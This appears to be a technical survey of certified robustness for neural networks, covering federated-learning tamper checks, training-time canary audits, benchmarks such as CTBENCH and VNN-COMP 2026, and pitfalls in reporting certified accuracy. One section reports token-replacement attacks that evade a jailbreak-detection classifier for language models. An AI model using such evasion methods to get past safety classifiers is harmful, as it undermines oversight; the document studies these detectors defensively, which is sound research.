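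Zizzo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the checks, and found that evasion became harder as the server checked more images.

*Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* uses randomised smoothing to certify federated models. But an honestly trained model might do badly on noisy images if it was trained only on PGD attacks, so a low certification score would be hard to interpret.

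### What one honest model can establish

A server cannot treat high accuracy under PGD as proof of honest training, because a tampered model can also have it. An honest model can have no certificates at its training radius, so missing certificates don't prove tampering either.

The workshop paper by Zizzo and colleagues lists one honest model for each dataset, and it would take many more to find out how often the acceptance rule makes mistakes. A server would also need to know how much the measurements vary between honest rounds, especially for the certified loss, because the rule, taken literally, rejects even an honest update that reduces the loss by 20%.

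The rule therefore seems best suited to the end of training, when honest updates change the model little. The simulated attackers waited until the model had nearly converged. Zizzo's group also assumed that attackers could not coordinate to lower the measurements gradually over several rounds. A rule based only on the previous round might miss such a gradual decline.

### Planting mislabelled images in the training data

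A defender who controls the training data can plant test cases in it, which Zizzo's server could not do. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, borrow the term "canary" for these cases from research on privacy. Their main audit of CIFAR-10 models has four steps:

1. Train a reference model, and choose 500 training images (1% of the total) that it seems easiest to push across a decision boundary.
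2. Relabel each image with the wrong class that the reference model ranks highest, leaving the image itself unchanged.
3. Train the model to be audited on the altered dataset.
4. For each canary that this model assigns to the wrong class as intended, use PGD to look for a small change that restores the true class.

To choose the images, they estimate the correct class's smallest lead within the radius as

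$$m(x)-\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1,$$

where $m(x)$ is its lead on the original image. The estimate treats the lead as a linear function of the input.

The table gives their results at 8/255, in percent. MART and TRADES are variants of adversarial training. MART puts more weight on misclassified images, and TRADES explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success on test images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
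|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.31 | 36.82 | 67.40 | 91.10 |
| MART | 52.72 | 35.49 | 80.60 | 88.59 |
| TRADES | 49.79 | 38.65 | 98.00 | 64.29 |

Jung and Szyller conclude that ordinary evaluation misses systematic failures. Comparing 36.82% with 91.10% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. An ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one on a test image, while the canary test turns a wrong answer into the right one on a training image chosen because it is close to a boundary.

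Their control experiment shows the same difficulty. They matched each canary with a similar training image and left that image's label unchanged. The PGD-trained model gave 23.80% of these controls the reference model's second choice. PGD could restore the true class for 99.16% of that group, using smaller changes than the canaries needed (an average of 2.82/255, compared with 3.87/255). Relabelling therefore made wrong answers more common but not easier to reverse.

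The restoration rate also depends on how often the model sees the canaries. In another experiment, putting ten copies of each canary in the training data instead of one reduced the rate from 65.60% to 35.88%. Accuracy under PGD also fell slightly, so the lower restoration rate did not indicate that the model was more robust.

### Certificates on the canaries

For their audit, Jung and Szyller trained a model with CROWN-IBP for a radius of 8/255, with canaries in the training data. Its average certified radius was about 11.7/255 on ordinary images and 2.3/255 on canaries, and about 4.6% of the canaries had a certified radius of zero. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 26.85%, close to the 25.82% of a model trained without canaries.

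They found a similar difference with randomised smoothing at $\sigma=0.25$. The average certified $\ell_2$ radius was 0.449 on ordinary images and 0.061 on canaries. By Cohen's formula, a radius of 0.449 requires about 96% of the noisy votes, and 0.061 requires about 60%.

A large certified radius on a canary would be undesirable because it would guarantee that the model keeps giving the wrong label. But the small radii show how uneven a model's guarantees can be, even when its test accuracy barely changes.

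The canaries also test the certificates. The CROWN-IBP model learned 164 of the 500 wrong labels, and for 52 of these PGD found a perturbation within 8/255 that restored the true class. None of the 52 perturbations was inside the canary's certified radius. A perturbation inside the radius would have disproved that canary's certificate, but finding none is only weak evidence that all the certificates are correct.

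Checking several radii added little time. Certifying a set of 2,500 canaries at 14 radii took less than seven minutes on one graphics processor, compared with over three hours to train the model.

### A text classifier that loses its certificates

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) uses certificates as its main argument for choosing one kind of text classifier over another. The classifiers flag toxic comments or jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model ignore its safety training. They read a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each represented by a list of numbers called an embedding.

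The toxicity classifier is a linear state-space model. It keeps a running state $x_t$ and updates it with each token's embedding $u_t$:

$$x_t = Ax_{t-1}+Bu_t, \qquad s = Cx_T.$$

If the final score $s$ is positive, the classifier labels the comment toxic. (The full model adds a term for the last token, which does not affect the argument.) An attacker may shift every number in every embedding by up to $\delta$, the perturbation radius.

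Thapliyal bounds the state with intervals. Let $a$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$, and $b$ the corresponding sum for $B$. After $T$ tokens, the half-width of the intervals is at most

$$\delta b\,(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{T-1}).$$

The sum stays below $1/(1-a)$ for texts of any length if $a$ is below 1, but grows without limit if $a$ is 1 or more. Thapliyal therefore added a penalty to the training loss whenever $a$ exceeded 1. The resulting model had $a=0.999$, compared with 1.091 without the penalty.

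The table shows the share of correctly classified comments that each model could certify.

| Radius | Constrained model | Unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

At the smallest radius, the constrained model leads by 18 points. At a radius of 0.002, it still certifies about one comment in eight, while the unconstrained model certifies none. But few of the certified comments are toxic. The percentages reported for toxic comments are consistent with a group of only 34 correctly classified examples, of which the constrained model certified 20 at the smallest radius and 2 at the largest.

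These radii are also very small in terms of text. Thapliyal compared them with the distances between embeddings of similar words and found that 0.0001 is well below the average effect of dropping a letter. A radius of 0.001 only reaches the lower end of the distances between synonyms. Even the 59.2% therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to typing errors.

### Whether the zero reflects the model or the bound

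For texts of 64 tokens, the sum in the formula changes gradually around $a=1$, which Thapliyal presents as the exact boundary between classifiers that can and cannot be certified. The sum is about 62 for $a=0.999$, 64 for $a=1$ and 66 for $a=1.001$. The unconstrained model has $a=1.091$, which gives a sum of about 2,900 and helps explain why that model loses its certificates so early.

The intervals are also less precise than Thapliyal claims. He calls them exact because the model is linear, but they have the weakness described in the theory section: taking absolute values at every step prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. Suppose $A$ replaces the state $(x_1,x_2)$ with

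$$0.9\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\;\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

After 64 steps, any initial difference between two states has shrunk to about 0.1% of its original size. The interval calculation instead multiplies the interval's width by $a = 1.27$ at each step, or by about five million in total, even though the true range of scores stays bounded for texts of any length.

An exact calculation is easy for a linear model. Multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values gives the true half-width of the score:

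$$\delta\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\|CA^kB\|_1.$$

A comment is robust if its score is further from zero than the value the formula gives. Applying the formula to the unconstrained model would show how many comments an attacker could flip at 0.002. The reported 0% doesn't show this, because the intervals may be too wide. The same calculation might also raise the constrained model's figures.

### The jailbreak detector

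The certificates in the table do not extend to Thapliyal's jailbreak detector, which has a more complicated architecture. The detector caught 517 of 520 prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions. A logistic regression on the average of each prompt's embeddings caught all 520.

Logistic regression can be certified, although Thapliyal argues that the state-space design is still worthwhile because a simpler detector cannot be. If every embedding shifts by at most $\delta$ in each coordinate, so does their average, and the score changes by at most $\delta\|w\|_1$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Logistic regression therefore has an exact certificate at every radius, and computing it takes almost no time.

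A certificate for a small radius in embedding space would not necessarily have covered the successful attacks on the state-space detector. Those attacks replaced whole tokens, which can move an embedding much further than such a radius allows. An attack that only shifted the embeddings, by a total $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.5, failed on all 20 prompts tested. The token attacks succeeded on 28 of 30 direct harmful requests using only the detector's scores, and on all 30 with full access to the model. Both kinds of token attack failed on requests wrapped in role-play or similar templates.

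## Benchmarks and surveys: which radii are reported and what they leave out

Most work on certified training reports results for the same five combinations of dataset and $\ell_\infty$ radius: MNIST at 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. Shared radii make methods easier to compare, but the best method at one radius may not be the best at another. The results also depend on tuning, the verifier and the time limit.

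### The conventional radii

Two of the five radii were already used for attacks in 2017, when Mądry's group trained MNIST networks at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Early verification papers, such as those by Tjeng's and Raghunathan's groups, used 0.1 for MNIST, and Gowal's group certified CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 in 2018. The oldest result for Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 in the CTBENCH benchmark is from 2020. Later researchers seem to have kept these values mainly for comparability. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, say they follow a 2024 paper's evaluation protocol. A radius kept for comparability may not match what an attacker could do to a particular system.

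The table shows the certified accuracies, in percent, that Mao and colleagues report in CTBENCH. TAPS bounds the first part of the network with IBP and attacks the rest with PGD. STAPS combines TAPS with the small boxes of SABR.

| Training | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.26 | 93.80 | 55.99 | 35.28 | 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.21 | 93.90 | 57.11 | 32.59 | 22.14 |
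| SABR | 98.40 | 93.68 | 63.61 | 35.34 | 20.96 |
| TAPS | 98.52 | 93.95 | 61.27 | 35.25 | 21.58 |
| STAPS | 98.47 | 93.64 | 64.21 | 35.11 | 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37 | 93.90 | 64.41 | 35.41 | 27.73 |

On CIFAR-10, STAPS beats plain IBP by 8 points at radius 2/255 but is slightly behind it at 8/255. CROWN-IBP is a point ahead of IBP at 2/255 and almost 3 points behind at 8/255. Each result comes from a separately trained network, so these are reversals in the ranking of training methods. The ranking of the same two trained networks can also change with the radius, as it did for the fixed-radius and adaptive networks of Nurlanov's group.

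At 8/255, five of the six methods are within 0.3 points of each other. When Kaulen's group retrained networks with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, so the order of these five means very little.

### How tuning changes the comparison

Papers on certified training have often copied results for older methods from previous publications, even when the verifier or time limit differed. Mao's group retrained every method with the same architecture and a systematic search for good settings. They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. In some of that code, for example, the averages used for normalisation changed partway through a training step, so different parts of the loss applied to slightly different networks.

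Almost every method improved, and the older ones often improved most. On MNIST at radius 0.3, MTL-IBP's lead over plain IBP shrank from 0.52 points in the original publications to 0.10. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR's lead over IBP fell from 2.6 points to 1.1. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, SABR's lead fell only from 10.0 points to 7.6, so most of the progress claimed in that setting was real.

Surveys of certified accuracy go out of date quickly. Mao and colleagues note that the benchmark by Li's group lists the best certified accuracy as 89% for MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and 51% for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, while newer methods exceed 93% and 62%.

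### Fronts instead of single points

CTBENCH reports one network per method and radius, although each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network found in the search is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The team ran 300 training trials for each method and setting, using quick incomplete verifiers to guide the search. It then verified a selection of the best networks with $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

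Older methods did much better than their published results suggested. In CTBENCH, SABR led CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by 10.3 points of clean accuracy and 6.5 points of certified accuracy. After the new search, two comparable networks differed by only 3.8 points of clean accuracy and 3.5 points of certified accuracy. SABR gave the highest clean accuracies at this radius, and MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy by a small margin.

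At 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, contributed networks to the combined front. The highest certified accuracy that Kaulen's group list for their own networks at this radius is 35.35%, from plain IBP, compared with 34.97% for IBP in 2021. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 52.85% for IBP in 2021 to 64.54% for MTL-IBP. The group conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. Most of the gain at 8/255 has been in clean accuracy, which rose from 48.94% to 52.59% for an IBP network with about the same certified accuracy.

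The verifier also matters more at the smaller radius. For one published MTL-IBP configuration at 2/255, CROWN alone certified 51.35% of the images and complete verification certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. Kaulen's group also compared the rankings of the MTL-IBP networks on the front under the two kinds of verifier. The rank correlation, which equals 1 for identical orders, was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255. With ten networks, the lower value is imprecise, but it suggests that a search guided by quick verifiers could miss some of the best networks at 2/255.

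### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen's group chose their settings on the test images, as earlier researchers had done, but call this practice "clearly problematic". To measure its effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a validation set made from 20% of the training images, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. The fronts from the original search were better everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. The group conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise. If the networks in the second search were not trained on the validation images, part of the difference might instead come from their smaller training set.

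Published certified accuracies are therefore probably somewhat higher than the same models would achieve on new images. The certificates still hold, because each is a proof about one particular test image.

### Shorter time limits

Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. This is a six- to sevenfold reduction, although the paper describes it as more than an order of magnitude. On Tiny ImageNet, the limit had to be 250 seconds to keep the same fronts.

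Short time limits therefore seem good enough for comparing these training methods. They may not be enough to determine whether a particular image is robust, because some proofs take longer than 100 seconds.

### How the verification competition sets its radii

The verification competition VNN-COMP has no standard radius. Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its networks, properties and time limits (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The time limits for one benchmark should total no more than six hours, so proposers have to choose between testing many images and testing many radii. One traffic-sign benchmark uses five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently in brightness steps) but only three images per network. With three networks and 480 seconds per problem, its time limits total exactly six hours.

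Some benchmark proposers also remove problems that are too easy. The benchmark for vision transformers uses a radius of 1/255 for two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained at 1/255 and the other at 2/255. It leaves out images that a strong PGD attack can break or a simple linear method can certify. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 problems, but this 61.5% is not a certified accuracy because it doesn't count the excluded images.

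Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 problems as proved. It may use a better method for transformers, but a faulty tool that always output "robust" would have got the same score, since no tool found a counterexample on this benchmark. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its perfect score on this one needs an independent check.

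In the 2026 competition, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN came first with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 2,279, and PyRAT was third with 1,814. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

Since 2026, the organisers have also required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated limits. In earlier years, a counterexample could break the problem's limits by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. This effectively made the radius slightly larger, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another found an accepted "counterexample" just outside the ball. Under the new rules, if the output meets the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do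 not use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

### The best current figures

One benchmark in the 2026 competition comes from six new MTL-IBP networks. Its proposer ran $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the sum of the certified and undecided shares, which is the highest robust accuracy each network could have.

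| Setting | Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
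| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

The standard network's certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255 is higher than the best results of De Palma and of Melis's group, and its clean accuracy is also higher. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower, but the wide network could still be more robust than the standard one, because the verifier left twice as many of its images undecided.

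For Tiny ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues report a higher certified accuracy of 30.67%, also with $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN and a limit of 1,000 seconds. Even a perfect verifier could certify at most 30.17% for the standard network in the table, so Kaulen's network is certainly more robust on the test images.

At 8/255, SortNet's 40.39% is still the highest certified accuracy. On MNIST, the best result at radius 0.1 is 98.52%, from TAPS in CTBENCH, verified with MN-BAB. The best at 0.3 is 94.00%, from plain IBP in the search by Kaulen's group, verified with $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN at 300 seconds per image.

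The competition used 60 problems from the six networks, chosen to include 18 that had already timed out at 1,000 seconds. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved 27 and refuted 11. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then computes linear bounds without splitting, also refuted 11 but proved none.

### Reporting the whole curve

Plotting certified accuracy against radius avoids the need to choose one radius in advance. With randomised smoothing, the curve takes no extra computation, because a single vote gives each image its certified radius. The table shows certified accuracy, in percent, at several $\ell_2$ radii for three CIFAR-10 models from Salman and colleagues.

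| Noise σ | Attack radius in training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 84 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 65 | 57 | 45 | 29 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 48 | 40 | 36 | 24 | 12 |

Each of the three models is the best at some radius. If a paper reported only the results at 0.25, the first model would look best, even though it has no certificates at 0.5.

Complete verifiers take a long time to check several radii. The SABR networks took 1,585 hours to verify at a single radius, and five radii could take several times as long. Starting with the largest radius would save some of this work, because a certificate at a large radius also covers the smaller ones. A curve of certified accuracy against radius doesn't separate the model's robustness from the verifier's limits unless a second curve shows accuracy under attack.

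### The distribution of critical radii

Bosman and colleagues estimate a critical radius, their term for the true robust radius, for each individual input. Their search runs several verification queries at different radii in parallel. When one query finishes, the search stops any others whose outcome is now certain and starts new ones in the remaining interval. If some queries time out, the result is only a lower bound on the critical radius.

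They applied this method to 12 MNIST networks. For 11 of them, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the critical radii follow a bell curve. If the median is $m$ and the logarithms have standard deviation $s$, the share of inputs with a critical radius above $\epsilon$ is

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln\epsilon-\ln m}{s}\right).$$

With $m=0.02$ and $s=0.5$, for example, about 92% of inputs would be robust at 0.01 and about 8% at 0.04. The values of $m$ and $s$ would describe the whole curve, and a sample of inputs would be enough to estimate them. The group also found no significant difference between training and test images on these networks.

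This shortcut fails where it would be most useful. Most of the adversarially trained networks tested did not have log-normal distributions. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a collection of traffic-sign photographs), complete verification of the convolutional networks took too much computation to give reliable distributions.

### Searching for the radius where the answer changes

If a binary search like that of Elsaleh and colleagues runs out of time, it still bounds the critical radius between the largest radius proved robust and the smallest radius with a counterexample.

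It is hardest to determine whether a network is robust near the critical radius, where the answer changes from "robust" to "not robust". *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a search that first tries 20 radii, spaced 0.02 apart, and then moves inwards from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query times out. Each query may take up to an hour, and many timed out near the critical radius. The search therefore often leaves a range of radii that the solver cannot classify within the time limit.

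*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) examines this difficulty on inputs that are robust by construction. Each input lies at a known distance of 0.02 from the decision boundary, and the verifier must prove robustness at radius $0.02-\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the worst point in the ball gets closer to the boundary, so $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN needs tighter bounds. Changing the number of inputs or hidden units had less effect than shrinking $\delta$.

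The result of a search also depends on the solver. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025), the search doubles the radius after each success until it finds an upper limit, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval. Solvers may try different radii, depending on what they can solve in time. The search is meant to find difficult test problems, and it works well for comparing solvers. But the share of these problems that a solver proves does not measure the network's robustness, because the search chose the radii for their difficulty.

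### The average certified radius

The average certified radius is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. It requires no choice of radius and increases whenever any input's certified radius does, so it suits a quick comparison of verifiers on the same network. It can be badly misleading for comparing networks, because a few inputs with very large radii can offset many with a radius of zero.

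With 100,000 samples, no model with $\sigma=0.12$ can be certified beyond a radius of 0.46. Salman's first model, which uses this $\sigma$, has accuracies of 84% at radius 0 and 66% at 0.25, so its average certified radius must be below 0.35. The third model's average is about 0.5 or more, although it misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images.

A smoothed classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label can have a higher average radius than the first model. It is right on a tenth of the images, and because every vote is unanimous, each of these images gets the largest possible radius, $3.81\sigma$. The average over the test set is then $0.381\sigma$, or 0.38 with $\sigma=1$. Increasing $\sigma$ raises the average without limit, while accuracy stays at 10%.

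With interval bounds, the average can also hide a difference between networks, as it did for Nurlanov's fixed-radius and adaptive networks. So it is safer to use an average alongside clean accuracy and at least a few points on the curve.

### What a reader needs to know about a certified accuracy

A radius has no meaning without its norm and scale. In *FocusBranch* (2026), $\epsilon=3$ means an attacker may change any three pixels by any amount, while in the traffic-sign benchmark it appears to mean an attacker may change every colour value by up to three brightness steps. *FocusBranch* proved 99.8% of its candidate problems at 3 pixels and 86.6% at 5, but neither figure is comparable with an $\ell_\infty$ result.

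The precision of a certified accuracy figure depends on the number of images tested. For a certified accuracy of about 35%, the 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point with 10,000 images, 4 with 500 and 9 with 100. If the ten images used for CTBENCH's near-zero figure on PGD-trained networks were a random sample, the verifier could still certify up to about 26% of the test set.

Readers also need to know whether the percentage includes misclassified images. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) takes the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images and drops those the network misclassifies, leaving 82 for a network at 2/255 and 56 for one at 8/255. A verifier that proved 41 of the 82 robust would have a success rate of 50%, but the network's certified accuracy would be 41% of the original 100 images.

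The bounding method and time limit indicate how much a better proof could raise certified accuracy. If a paper left out the verifier, the MTL-IBP configuration's results of 51.35% under CROWN and 63.24% under complete verification would look like they came from two different networks. The upper limit on certified accuracy comes from an attack at the same radius on the same images, or from the counterexamples that a complete verifier finds.

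The competition's description of the standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 gives the norm, the verification radius, the verifier, the time limit and the number of images, but not the exact training radius, which can differ from the verification radius. With 66.04% of the images certified and 6.58% undecided, the remaining 27.38% must be misclassified or have a counterexample.
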